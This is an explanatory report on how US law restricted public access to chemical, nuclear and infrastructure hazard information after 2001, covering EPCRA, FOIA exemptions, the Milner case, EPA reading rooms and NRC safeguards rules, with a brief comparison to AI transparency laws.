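# How the United States restricted public hazard information after 2001, and what that implies for AI transparency

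## What public hazard disclosure was for, and how it can be restricted

Public hazard disclosure is the practice of requiring companies and government agencies to tell people about nearby dangers, such as which chemicals a plant stores, how far a leak could travel, or what an inspector found. In the United States it rests on the right to know, the principle that people who live near a hazard have a claim to hear about it, which Congress wrote into federal law in 1986. Because facts that help neighbours may also help attackers, the federal government has restricted four kinds of hazard information: the worst-case scenarios of chemical plants, the security details of nuclear facilities, engineering data about energy infrastructure, and early notice of some cyber incidents at publicly traded companies.

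### Bhopal and the laws that followed

On 2 December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate gas over the city. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published differing figures for the toll. Its chronology, *EPCRA Milestones Through the Years*, gives 3,800 dead and tens of thousands injured, while its *What is EPCRA?* gives more than 2,000 people killed or severely injured.

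The agency's first response, in June 1985, was a voluntary programme to make communities aware of chemical hazards and help them plan for accidents. Two months later a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, leaked two chemicals used to make a pesticide. The leak injured six workers and sent more than a hundred residents to hospital. Federal workplace inspectors proposed fines of $32,100, then agreed to accept $4,400 if the company bought a simulator to train its workers. Local opinion was divided, with thirty people suing for $88 million and hundreds marching in the company's support.

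Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) on 17 October 1986, as part of a law that renewed Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. Half of the Act concerns planning. Each state has an emergency response commission, which divides the state into districts. Each of the more than 3,000 districts nationwide has a local committee that must write an emergency plan and review it every year. The committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital staff, and people from the plants, community groups and the press. The plan must identify where an emergency could start, set out response procedures and name the person in charge.

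The other half of the Act concerns reporting. A facility must notify the authorities when it releases certain chemicals, and it must compile information about the hazardous substances it keeps on site. Some of that information routinely goes to state and local authorities, and more specific data must be available on request to officials or any member of the public. The Act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, for which facilities in certain industries report each year how much of each listed chemical they released or otherwise managed. EPA publishes the results. At the first deadline, in July 1988, more than 19,000 manufacturing facilities submitted over 74,000 reports.

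The 1986 Act dealt mostly with what a community should know and how it should respond to an accident. In 1990 Congress turned to prevention and amended the Clean Air Act to require accident-prevention and emergency-response programmes at facilities with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. EPA's rule, published on 20 June 1996, requires each facility to file a risk management plan (RMP) describing its hazards and prevention work. The underlying programme must include a five-year accident history and an offsite consequence analysis, which estimates how far an accidental release, including the worst case, would reach and how many people live within that distance. EPA says about 13,000 facilities have plans on file.

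### Three jobs

Disclosure under these laws has three jobs, and each needs a different kind of information.

Hazard disclosure warns people. Firefighters need to know what is inside a burning warehouse, and residents need to know whether to leave or to shut the windows. Congress expanded these warnings in 2018, when it required that community water systems be promptly notified of releases that might reach their source water. A warning has to be specific to the site and arrive in time. A plant can give a fire chief much of this information in confidence, but households cannot prepare for a danger that only the fire chief knows about.

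Disclosure also puts pressure on firms. When a company must publish its emissions, neighbours, investors and reporters can compare its plants with others nearby. EPA describes the Toxics Release Inventory as "a strong incentive for companies to reduce pollution", but this is the agency's praise for its own programme, not a measurement of its effect. Because the pressure depends on comparison, outsiders need data they can copy, sort and rank across thousands of sites, and one plant's figures are much less useful alone.

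Disclosure also lets outsiders check the regulator. EPCRA gives enforcement powers to citizens, local governments and states as well as to EPA, and a 1989 self-help manual for local committees explained how to use them when a facility did not comply. People need disclosure to use these powers, because they cannot complain about a missing report without knowing what the company should have filed. Checking the regulator requires the most from a disclosure system, because outsiders need enough detail to redo the regulator's work and the freedom to publish the result. A reporter who may read a file but not quote from it can discover that an inspector missed something and still be unable to prove it.

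### The Freedom of Information Act and its strongest exemption

EPCRA puts duties on companies, while the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 puts them on federal agencies. As the Congressional Research Service (2020) explains, FOIA replaced an older provision that let agencies withhold records "in the public interest" and gave requesters no way to sue over a refusal. FOIA requires agencies to publish certain materials without being asked and to release other records to anyone who requests them. Requesters need not be American or give a reason, and their identity generally does not matter. An agency that refuses a request may have to defend its decision before a federal judge, who can order it to produce the records.

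FOIA covers only "agency records", meaning records that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request comes in. That includes a risk management plan in EPA's files but not a safety study that never leaves a company's offices, and FOIA does not require an agency to obtain such a study.

Nine exemptions allow, but generally do not require, an agency to withhold records such as classified material, confidential business information and some law enforcement files. An agency cannot use them to withhold records from Congress, which the executive branch interprets to mean each chamber and its committees.

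Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute orders or allows an agency to withhold. Under the test in the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, the other statute must either leave the agency no discretion, or set criteria for withholding or name particular types of material. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3* gives the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as an example of the second type. It lets officials release certain nuclear data only if they can do so "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

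Exemption 3 is an agency's strongest legal basis for withholding unclassified hazard information, for two reasons. First, the agency need not show that release would do harm. In 2016 Congress barred agencies from withholding a record unless they could reasonably foresee harm from its release, but this rule does not apply to Exemption 3. The American Society of Access Professionals (2024), in training slides for people who handle requests, quotes a federal appeals court saying that the amendment limited withholding under all the exemptions "except Exemption 3". Second, judges review less. They generally ask only whether the statute the agency cites qualifies and whether the record falls within it. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in 2008 that what counts is "the nature of the document, not its contents". So if a resident argues that a particular map is harmless, or that the public needs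 it more than an attacker would, the court might not consider the argument.

An agency can withhold information under Exemption 3 only if an Act of Congress provides for it. Courts look for the intention to withhold in the statute's text, and they have rejected agencies' claims when they did not find it, as when the Interior Department relied on the Endangered Species Act. Statutes passed since 28 October 2009 must also cite the exemption expressly.

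### Milner and the end of a shortcut

For thirty years agencies had an easier way to withhold records. Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", which suggests routine matters such as parking and sick leave. In 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington extended it to a manual that taught government agents surveillance techniques, reasoning that Congress could not have meant to help people evade the law. Under this reading, which lawyers called "High 2", an agency could withhold a predominantly internal record if releasing it would significantly risk circumvention of the law. Three other appeals courts adopted this reading, but three had already read the exemption more narrowly.

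In 2003 and 2004, Glen Milner, an activist who lived on Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the Navy for data about its munitions depot on nearby Indian Island. The data gave the minimum safe distances between stores of explosives, and the Navy had also drawn maps showing the effects of hypothetical explosions. Milner wanted to know whether the surrounding community was in danger, much the same question that an offsite consequence analysis answers for a chemical plant. The Navy refused under High 2, and the appeals court agreed that the maps would show a terrorist the best targets.

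In *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on the word "personnel" in Exemption 2, which in ordinary use concerns hiring, pay and discipline, not maps of blast zones. She also argued that Congress would have had no reason to add a rule about circumvention of the law to Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement records, in 1986 if Exemption 2 already did the same thing. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, he thought the old reading was reasonable and practical, and saw no sense in making Congress act just to preserve what agencies had done for decades.

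The majority acknowledged the Navy's strong security interest, pointed to other exemptions, and said the government could ask Congress for a new one. In December 2011 Congress passed a statute under Exemption 3 that allows the Defense Department to withhold "critical infrastructure security information", and the following June the department used it to withhold the Indian Island maps. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption* reports that Milner settled, and that the Navy paid more than $75,000 in legal fees but never released the maps. Federal agencies cited Exemption 2 in 79,544 withholdings in 2009 and 24,440 in 2011. That drop is weak evidence of greater openness, since the Justice Department had advised agencies on which other exemptions might protect the same records.

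Still, the replacement was better for requesters than High 2. The Defense Department must put its decision in writing, weigh the public interest against the risk, and publish the result. Milner thought he got more under the new statute than under the old doctrine. The papers he received included the Navy's plan for a munitions ship on fire, which was to move it out into the water and scuttle it before it could explode.

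### What a restriction can limit

Under FOIA, an agency's only option between full release and refusal is to redact the exempt passages and release the rest to everyone. A requester's identity generally doesn't matter under the Act, so an agency cannot use it to give a map to a family living near a hazard and deny the same map to a saboteur. More selective restrictions require a separate statute, rule or agreement.

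Such controls can limit the content, audience, format and timing of disclosure. The government may remove plant names or technical detail, or give access only to people who have a recognised need or have signed a promise of secrecy. It may let the public read a paper copy in a government office but not take a copy home, or it may publish everything after a delay. It can also combine these limits. EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) describes a law that used all four. For the first year, EPA could publish worst-case data only without identifying the plants, though officials and qualified researchers had fuller access. The government had to assess the risks of posting the data on the internet, and the exemption from FOIA would expire if no regulations appeared within that year.

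The kind of limit the government chooses determines which of disclosure's three jobs suffers. A delay of a few weeks could make a warning useless but hardly matters to a researcher comparing ten years of emissions. Limits on format are meant to address the aggregation problem, in which individually harmless facts may become useful to an attacker once somebody gathers them in one searchable place. But a searchable collection also lets outsiders rank plants against each other, so a reading room that informs a patient neighbour removes most of the pressure on firms. Limits on audience can keep emergency responders fully informed while ending any independent check on the regulator. Limits on content are the hardest to judge from outside, because the reader cannot tell whether the missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed a company.

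### Which restrictions followed 9/11

This kind of secrecy, which Americans tend to associate with the attacks of 11 September 2001, only partly dates from them. Concern about domestic terrorism was older, and EPA's emergency programme had already expanded to cover terrorist acts after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995.

| Date | What changed | Relation to 9/11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect safeguards information, the unclassified details of how operators guard nuclear plants and materials | 21 years earlier |
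| 1999 | President Clinton signed the law on worst-case scenarios for chemical plants on 5 August | Two years earlier; the internet was the main worry |
| 2001 to 2003 | Agencies took documents off their public websites, and in 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) set up a category for critical energy infrastructure information (CEII) | A direct response |
| 2016 | FERC widened the category to "energy/electric" infrastructure, under a statute that exempts the electric part from FOIA | Indirect: an extension of the post-9/11 category |
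| 2023 | The Securities and Exchange Commission made listed companies report serious cyber incidents promptly, with a delay if the Attorney General finds a danger to national security or public safety | None; the duty and the exception arrived together |

Legislators who write AI transparency laws now face the same choice. Recent state laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish how they assess and control severe risks, and allow them to redact passages first. The public may learn from a test result that a model can help with a cyberattack, and an attacker may learn from the same result which model to try and which safeguard to work around.

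## Chemical plants: worst-case scenarios moved to reading rooms

The long dispute over chemical plants concerns one part of the risk management plan, the offsite consequence analysis. Neighbours can use it to learn whether their street is in danger, but an attacker who could compare thousands of these analyses might learn which plant in the country would harm the most people.

### What an analysis contains

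The company first specifies the chemical's name, concentration and physical state, and how much of it escapes, how fast and for how long. It then sets the conditions that affect the spread, such as wind speed, air stability and the surrounding terrain. It can also account for passive safety systems, such as a wall around a tank, or active ones, such as a water spray. A model uses these inputs to calculate the "distance to endpoint". *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (EPA and Department of Justice, 2000), the rule that governs access to the analyses, defines this as how far a toxic or flammable cloud, a blast or radiant heat would travel before it could no longer cause serious short-term harm.

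That distance is the radius of a circle centred on the plant, called the vulnerable zone. The company reports how many people live in the zone and which public places and natural areas it contains, and may attach a map.

For example, suppose a plant's largest tank holds 20,000 pounds of a toxic gas, and in the scenario all of it escapes in ten minutes, or 2,000 pounds a minute. Suppose also that the modeled distance to endpoint, with a light wind and flat land, is three miles. The vulnerable zone is then a circle of about 28 square miles (π × 3²). If 1,500 people live in each square mile, the company reports about 42,000 residents inside the zone.

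Small differences in distance matter because the area of the circle grows with the square of its radius. At six miles, the circle would cover 113 square miles and, at the same density, contain about 170,000 people. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the programme, cites data showing that 90% of worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are within six miles.

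These totals are not casualty forecasts, because a cloud drifts downwind and would cross only part of the circle, and the analysis does not estimate how likely the tank is to fail. Two companies with similar tanks may also report different distances because they used different models or assumptions. EPA and the Department of Justice accepted in 2000 that the analysis does not communicate risk by itself, but argued that it becomes useful when people read it with the rest of the plan and compare it with the analyses of similar plants, although security agencies feared such comparisons.

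### From EPA's website to an Act of Congress

EPA originally intended everyone to be able to make these comparisons. It had adopted the idea behind the 1986 right-to-know law, that regulation alone cannot guarantee safety and that informed residents and local officials would work with plants to prevent accidents. The programme covered more than 15,000 facilities, so EPA designed an electronic form for submitting the plans so that it could post them directly on the internet.

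The Federal Bureau of Investigation and other law enforcement and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could anonymously search the plans for an American plant to attack. EPA responded by posting the plans without sections 2 to 5, which contain the offsite consequence analysis.

Anyone could still use FOIA to request the missing sections, and any database EPA built from them, in electronic form. One successful requester could have posted the whole collection online. EPA could not create a new exemption itself.

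In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted chemical plants' worst-case analyses from FOIA for at least a year while the government assessed the risks of posting them online. The Act also required the President to assess how far disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents, and then to issue a regulation that minimised the combined danger of accidental and deliberate releases. President Clinton delegated these tasks to the Attorney General and the head of EPA.

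The Act kept a searchable national database off the internet, as the security agencies had asked, and set criminal penalties for officials who released the restricted documents. It restricted particular documents but not the facts in them. Representative John Dingell told the House that the Act addressed the posting of a large database and would not stop officials from telling communities about individual plants.

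Right-to-know groups lost electronic access to the analyses, but the regulation had to let any member of the public see paper copies for a limited number of facilities anywhere in the United States. The Act also required every facility to summarise its analysis for the public once, at a meeting or in a notice, by 1 February 2000. Facilities could choose how much detail to give.

A company could still publish its full analysis, but it then had to notify EPA. By August 2000 about 1,000 facilities, roughly one in fifteen, had done so. EPA listed their names on its website but would not hand out their analyses, even though the companies had released them without restriction. The Act did not require any plant to improve its security or store less of a dangerous chemical, though it directed the Justice Department to study security at the sites. Some commenters on the later regulation argued that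 if the public was to have less information, companies should have to take such steps in return. EPA and the Justice Department replied that the Act required them to regulate the distribution of information, not the plants. The Act's title mentions fuels because a separate part relaxed the programme's requirements for them.

### The August 2000 rule

EPA and the Justice Department published a proposed rule in April 2000, received 68 comments and issued the final rule on 4 August, one day before the deadline. The Justice Department's assessment found that posting parts of the analyses online would help someone choose a target, while EPA's found that public disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. To address both findings, the rule lets people read the analyses but makes it hard to collect them.

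Anyone may read the scenarios at a federal reading room without giving a reason, after showing government-issued photo identification and signing a sheet. Some rooms accept visitors without notice, but at others, according to the EPA fact sheet on the rule, readers must call at least three days ahead and name the facilities that interest them. A resident who does not know the names of nearby plants has to look them up first.

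The identification check helps enforce a monthly limit on reading, and EPA and the Department of Justice also expected it to deter criminals, who prefer to conceal their interest. Staff keep the sign-in sheets for up to three years, and investigators may use them. To protect readers' privacy, the rooms do not index the sheets by name. This makes the sheets a weak way to enforce the limit, since a clerk in Chicago can't see who visited a room in Denver. The agencies decided against a national database of readers and relied on a signed statement that the visitor had not exceeded the limit, with possible criminal penalties for lying.

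The limit is ten facilities per calendar month, anywhere in the country. EPA's 2026 proposal describes it as ten a year, but the limit in the rule's text is monthly. The agencies chose ten because 82% of the counties with any covered facilities had ten or fewer, so most people could read about every plant in their county in one visit. Some commenters thought ten a month was too generous and suggested ten a year. Others pointed out that ten would not cover all the plants in heavily industrial areas.

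The final rule solved the problem for industrial areas by letting readers see analyses for local plants in addition to the ten. Readers who prove where they live or work, for example with a driving licence or a pay stub, may see the analysis for every plant in their local emergency planning committee's district, and for any plant outside it whose vulnerable zone reaches into the district. The agencies had first hoped that the committees would provide this access themselves, but many commenters said the committees lacked the money or were unwilling.

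The ten-facility limit applies to each person, not to organisations, because the Act guaranteed access to any member of the public. One person reading ten analyses a month would take 125 years to get through all 15,000. A group of 125 people could in principle do it in a year, but they would have to write everything down by hand.

Readers may take handwritten notes but may not photocopy the pages or take them away. Several commenters objected that people could type up their notes and post them online. The agencies answered that access would mean little if readers had to rely on memory, and that notes were less dangerous than copies because they take a long time to transcribe and nobody would trust them as much as a government document. The agencies also refused to mail copies to people's homes, even with proof of address, because a group could set up a false residence, and one scanned copy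 could go online for anyone to read.

The rule requires at least 50 reading rooms across the United States and its territories, and the government set up 55. They are in federal buildings, which are typically open only during normal business hours. The agencies said they intended to have rooms in virtually every state with covered facilities. In October 2012, EPA's web page *Federal Reading Rooms* listed rooms in six Florida cities but none in 14 states, among them Arizona, Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia. Almost all the rooms EPA ran were open by appointment only.

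State and local bodies may, but need not, open their own reading rooms. Local committees, fire departments and planning offices may show people the analyses for plants that affect their district, and they need not check identification, limit how many facilities a person can look up, or keep records. The agencies accepted these looser rules because most districts have few plants, so a person could not collect much in one place. They also feared that stricter rules would discourage local bodies from taking part. State offices cover far more plants and must check where the reader lives or works.

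### What the public could see online

The rule divided the contents of an analysis between the internet and the reading room.

| On EPA's website | Only on paper |
|---|---|
| Concentration and physical state of the chemical | Name of the chemical |
| Duration of the worst-case release | Description of the scenario, quantity released and release rate |
| Wind speed, stability of the air, topography and the model used | Distance to endpoint |
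| Passive and active safety systems | Residents, public places and natural areas inside the circle, and any map |

A person at home could therefore look up the wind speed a company had assumed, but not the chemical or how far it would travel. Some commenters argued that the online items were meaningless without the rest. The agencies thought descriptions of the safety systems were worth publishing because residents could use them to question a company about its precautions. They agreed that the chemical's name would also help the public, but kept it off the website because of the aggregation problem, which the rule calls "mosaic" concerns. An attacker could use some of the technical items to calculate the withheld distance.

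The rule created the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System for people who wanted a simpler answer. A person submits an address and learns whether it might lie inside at least one vulnerable zone. The system does not name the plant or chemical or give the distance, but it tells people where they can find out more. Some commenters complained that this would alarm people without telling them what to be alarmed about, and others worried about house prices. The agencies left out the plant's name because otherwise anyone could get it immediately and anonymously.

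### What officials may share, and the penalties

Officials can get much more information than the public. Federal, state and local officials can get the analyses in electronic form for "official use", which means preventing, planning for or responding to accidental releases. Members of local emergency planning committees and volunteer firefighters count as officials. State and local officials can request data on plants in any state, and may share data about their own state's plants with colleagues there and in neighbouring states.

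Officials may tell the public what an analysis contains but may not release the documents. A fire chief may say at a public meeting, or write in a letter, that a cloud from the local plant could travel three miles and reach a school. The chief may not hand out sections 2 to 5 of the plan or EPA's database, even with small changes to the layout. The agencies reasoned that documents in these formats could easily be compiled into a national database, unlike remarks at a meeting.

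Officials and qualified researchers also may not publish a statewide or national ranking of named facilities based on the restricted data. A state official could warn each town separately about its plant but could not publish a list of the ten plants in the state that threaten the most people. Officials who work out the same figures from other sources are exempt. The ban removes much of the pressure that disclosure puts on firms, since reporters used emissions data to publish such rankings of the worst polluters.

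An official or researcher who breaks the ban on public release faces civil liability, and also criminal liability if they knew the release was unlawful. Passing the documents to another official without authority carries civil liability. Members of the public may use the notes they take in the reading rooms however they like.

Even so, the threat of prosecution made some officials cautious. While writing the rule, the agencies learned that many state and local officials thought the Act might forbid them to discuss the data at all. Several commenters from state and local committees said fear of criminal liability had kept them from requesting analyses they were entitled to have. The agencies clarified in the final rule that officials may share the facts, and they promised further guidance. The commenters' accounts date from the Act's first year, so they do not show how long the caution lasted.

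### How often people used the system

In 2000, the agencies expected about 20,000 people a year to use the zone indicator and 5,000 of them to look for more information. They also expected about 1,000 local committees to be providing access by the third year.

Use has fallen far short of this. *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a paperwork filing EPA prepared in 2025, reports 36 visits to EPA's reading rooms from 2022 to 2024, an average of 12 a year. Most reading-room visits take place at EPA's headquarters in Washington. The state and local agencies that EPA contacted for earlier filings had recorded no visits, but EPA assumes they receive five a year in total, to be on the safe side. EPA estimates that the zone indicator receives 322 queries a year, less than 2% of the original forecast, but it carried that figure over from the previous filing without a new count.

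The filing also shows that the rooms now involve little work. Staff print the plans a visitor requests, watch that nobody copies them, and shred them afterwards. EPA estimates that this takes 24 hours a year across all the federal rooms, while training staff to handle the documents takes 55. It assumes that each visitor reads ten plans, so 12 visitors would read 120 plans a year, fewer than 1% of those on file.

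EPA says visits are low because they were already declining before the Covid-19 pandemic and because people can now get risk management plan data from an outside website called Right to Know. If the website carries only what EPA releases on request, it can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who wanted the worst-case distance would still need a reading room. The procedure probably also puts people off, since a visitor must know the plant's name, make an appointment and travel to a federal building on a working day. EPA's 2000 assessment found that people use information more when it is easy to reach. But there is no count of people who wanted to visit and gave up, so the figures don't show how much is due to inconvenience and how much to lack of interest.

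The reading rooms get 12 visits a year, but people can learn about the analyses in other ways. Officials can tell residents what the analyses contain, and companies can publish their own analyses. Between 2022 and 2024, an average of 38 officials and other authorised users a year registered for online access to the data, about three times the number of visitors to the reading rooms.

### After 11 September 2001

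The 2000 rule relied on the rest of the risk management plan staying online. Several commenters had warned that without the worst-case scenarios the public could not judge whether EPA's programme was working. EPA and the Department of Justice replied that changes in the scenario figures were a poor measure of a plant's practices, and that people could judge those practices better from the accident histories and the descriptions of prevention and response programmes, which were already on the internet.

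After the attacks of 11 September 2001, EPA took the plans off its website, including the parts that the 1999 Act had left open. By October 2012, EPA's page on reading rooms listed those parts as "available on request". Anyone who wanted a plant's accident history had to ask EPA under FOIA or find a state or local official with access to the data. EPA acknowledges that it restricted the whole database, although the law restricts only the offsite consequence analysis.

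Release on request slows people down but does not keep the information secret. FOIA requesters may publish what they receive, so one person's request can serve everyone else. Republishing weakened the restriction, and EPA now cites the Right to Know website in its own filing as a reason that few people visit the reading rooms. By the time of the 2000 rule, some organisations had also published databases of worst-case scenarios they had worked out themselves. The agencies considered these less accurate than the companies' own analyses, because outsiders lacked details about each site. The restriction therefore left the public to depend on copies and estimates that EPA did not maintain.

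### Three rules in seven years

EPA then changed its mind three times about whether companies should have to answer the public's questions. These changes concerned the unrestricted parts of the plans, and the worst-case scenarios stayed in the reading rooms throughout.

In January 2017, at the end of the Obama administration, EPA gave any member of the public the right to request chemical hazard information from a facility, which had to reply within 45 days. The facility also had to advertise that the information was available, for example on its website or social media, and hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

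In December 2019, under President Trump, EPA withdrew the right to request information but kept the public meetings. It decided that the 2017 rule had given too little weight to security, citing the Justice Department's 2000 assessment. It was specifically concerned that people could anonymously get a more consolidated form of information that had previously been public but scattered. This extended the aggregation argument from the worst-case scenarios to information that Congress had never restricted.

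In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored the right to request information but gave it only to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of the facility. It chose six miles because most worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within that range. Facilities had to provide the information in more than one language and keep records of requests for five years. They also had to disclose "declined recommendations", the company's reasons for not closing certain gaps between the plant's original safety standards and current ones.

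The Public Data Tool, a website EPA released with the 2024 rule, proved more important for access than the rule itself. It put most of the unrestricted contents of the plans online, with a map. For the first time since the removals after 2001, a resident could look up a plant on a government site without asking anyone. EPA took the tool offline in April 2025.

### The 2026 proposal

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to write the data tool into its regulations and to end facilities' duty to answer requests. The tool would show the names and safety data sheets of each facility's regulated chemicals, along with the facility's accident history, scheduled emergency exercises, and emergency response information, including the telephone number of the local emergency planning committee. The worst-case scenarios would stay in the reading rooms.

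The proposal would also make the tool harder to search by removing the map and letting people search only by county or facility name. EPA presents this as a balance between openness and security, but says it knows of no new data linking the publication of sensitive plan information to more crime or deliberate releases.

Unlike the 2024 rule, the proposal would not require people to live or work near a plant to get information about it, or to wait up to 45 days for a reply. The information would also come in the same form for every facility. But residents would lose the right to request information from the company, including information in other languages and the recommendations the company declined. EPA estimates that ending the information duties would save companies about $12.7 million a year, or about 5% of the savings it expects from the whole proposal. Most of the total savings would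 come from dropping requirements to assess and adopt safer technology.

A search by county would also miss plants just across the county line, even if a chemical cloud from one of them could reach the resident's home. EPA argues that the search would be enough for anyone within six miles of a plant, but a resident near a border would have to know to search the next county as well. The reading-room rule covers plants outside a district if their vulnerable zones reach into it, but the tool would not include vulnerable zones at all. A careful resident could use the zone indicator to find out whether the house was at risk, search the tool for plants in each nearby county, and then visit a reading room to learn which plant's vulnerable zone included the address.

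EPA finds many weaknesses in the existing ways for the public to get chemical hazard information. It says that even large states have a limited number of reading rooms, which are generally not close to the communities at risk. It considers the rooms necessary for the worst-case scenarios but inefficient for information that Congress did not restrict.

EPA would refer people to their local committee for anything the tool does not show. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so about a third may have nobody to answer questions. EPA argues that the tool would fill some of the gaps that inactive committees leave and make clear where they are.

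EPA asked for comments by 10 April 2026 on the proposal and on two alternatives. One would keep the modified tool but leave it out of the regulations, so a later administration could remove it without changing a rule. The other would take the tool offline permanently and return to reading rooms, official contacts and FOIA requests. EPA warned that the second alternative might leave communities and emergency responders without critical information. That option could also be unlawful, because FOIA requires agencies to make records available electronically when people have requested them three or more times and are likely to request them again.

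## Nuclear plants: marked categories and need-to-know access

On 30 June 1980 Congress added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials, to prohibit the unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information. The section restricts the facts themselves, whereas the 1999 law on chemical plants restricted particular documents but left people free to discuss the facts in them. After September 2001 the NRC also withheld material outside the 1980 definition, under tests that it wrote itself and changed several times.

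### What counts as safeguards information

Section 147, in the U.S. Code, covers information that meets two conditions. The information must reveal in detail how a particular company guards or accounts for nuclear material, or where the equipment vital to a plant's safety is and how the company protects it. The NRC must also have reason to expect that disclosure would significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage, and so endanger the public or national defence. A guard's patrol schedule would meet both conditions, but a report that a company trains its operators badly would meet neither, even if it embarrassed the company.

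Congress limited this power in several ways. The NRC may apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public, and it cannot use section 147 to withhold information from congressional committees. It also cannot prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of material such as spent reactor fuel. Whenever it issues a regulation or order under the section, it must tell Congress what it intends to protect and why a lighter restriction would not be enough. A requester can challenge the NRC's decision in court, although records covered by section 147 fall under Exemption 3, which limits what the judge will consider. The NRC also had to report to Congress every three months on how it was using the power, but that requirement ended in May 2000, sixteen months before the attacks.

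The regulation that implements the section, eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, lists what companies and officials must protect, including a site's complete security plan, alarm layout, lock combinations, guards' duress codes, and the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It excludes alarm layouts and design features that the public can easily see.

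Some of the protection is temporary. The timetable for a series of spent fuel shipments stops being safeguards information ten days after the last shipment. The NRC withholds the parts of an inspection report that describe a weakness in a plant's security until the company has corrected it. It then decides whether to release them, considering whether plants with similar systems might have the same weakness.

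### Who may see it

To see safeguards information, a person must have a need to know, a criminal history check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), and a background check or other evidence that they are trustworthy and reliable. Need to know means that the person requires the information for a recognised task, so a security guard at one plant is not automatically entitled to see another plant's plan. The regulation exempts people in certain occupations from the checks but not from the need-to-know test. In 2005 Congress required more people to give fingerprints for the FBI check.

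Each page carries a marking at the top and bottom. The first page must also give the date of the decision to protect the document and the name and title of the person who made it. Holders must lock the document away when nobody authorised is with it, and they may work on it only on a computer that outsiders cannot reach through a network. If they send it by post, they must use two envelopes, and the outer one must not indicate what is inside. The document must be removed from the category when its information no longer meets the criteria.

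Unlike visitors to a chemical reading room, people whom the NRC allows to read a nuclear security plan may not tell their neighbours what it contains. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $100,000 under *42 U.S.C. § 2282*, and a wilful violation is a crime. The penalties apply to "any person, whether or not a licensee", which includes activists and reporters.

### The looser label

The NRC also labels some material sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI). Its policy defines this as information whose loss, misuse or unauthorised release could foreseeably harm the public interest, someone's commercial interests or privacy, or the running of federal programmes. The policy divides SUNSI into nine groups, including one for allegations and one for investigations.

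This definition is much broader than the one in section 147. Officials do not have to connect a document to theft or sabotage, because harm to the NRC's own programmes is enough. The label comes from agency policy, not statute, so it does not by itself entitle the NRC to refuse a FOIA request. Its main effect is on what the NRC publishes without being asked. Residents can request a document that the NRC has left off its website, but only if they know or guess that it exists.

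In the first weeks after the 2001 attacks, NRC staff had neither a name nor written criteria for the new category of information. In 2002 they were calling it "sensitive homeland security information", and the agency adopted the SUNSI label later.

### How staff chose what to remove in 2001

Internal emails show that staff had to decide quickly and disagreed about how far to go. On the afternoon of 26 September 2001, Susan Frant proposed removing two items from the NRC's website. One was a registry of sealed radioactive sources and the devices that contain them. She saw it as a self-contained guide to the devices' weaknesses, although state regulators used it extensively. The other was a June 1999 petition from Nevada about possible terrorist attacks on spent fuel shipments. Removing the petition would have hidden a state's warning along with anything an attacker might learn from it. Frant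 thought that inspection reports and incident databases were outside the scope of the review.

Within half an hour a colleague, William Brach, asked whether to withdraw safety analysis reports from the public document room and other places, because most of them described sites in detail and included maps. Mindy Landau, who was handling the review, pointed out that federal depository libraries and local libraries also had copies. Matthews (2001), in *more on material to be considered for removal from website*, advised them to limit the effort to the web. He thought searching the public document database without clear guidance and a legal basis would raise more issues than staff could handle at short notice.

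Staff went further anyway. On 4 October, NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001) told employees that the agency was deleting the Plant Information Books and the emergency plans for particular facilities from both its website and its online library, the Agencywide Documents Access and Management System (ADAMS). The NRC acknowledged that people could still find paper and microfiche copies around the country, but said it would no longer make them "conveniently available". Staff were not to give copies to the public. People living near a reactor had an obvious use for the emergency plans, which concern what happens in an accident.

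On 9 October an official asked for five documents to be removed from ADAMS and deleted. A colleague asked whether they contained safeguards information, because staff would delete such documents from both the public and internal libraries but keep merely sensitive ones in the internal library. In *Removal of Documents from ADAMS*, Matthews (2001) confirmed that all five were safeguards information. The NRC said in 2004 that it had never "permitted" such material in ADAMS. These statements can both be true if the five documents were there by mistake, or if staff decided only after the attacks that they met the definition.

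The NRC shut down its website on 10 October 2001. Its *Response to Inquiries* (2001), a set of prepared answers from the same day, said the agency had removed information that "could conceivably be of help to adversaries". It also said the agency would not provide a list of what it had removed, because the list might help adversaries too.

The site was down for about a week, and the NRC removed more than 1,000 documents. In mid-December, staff were still planning how to restore the pages on each reactor's safety performance.

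### Getting a list

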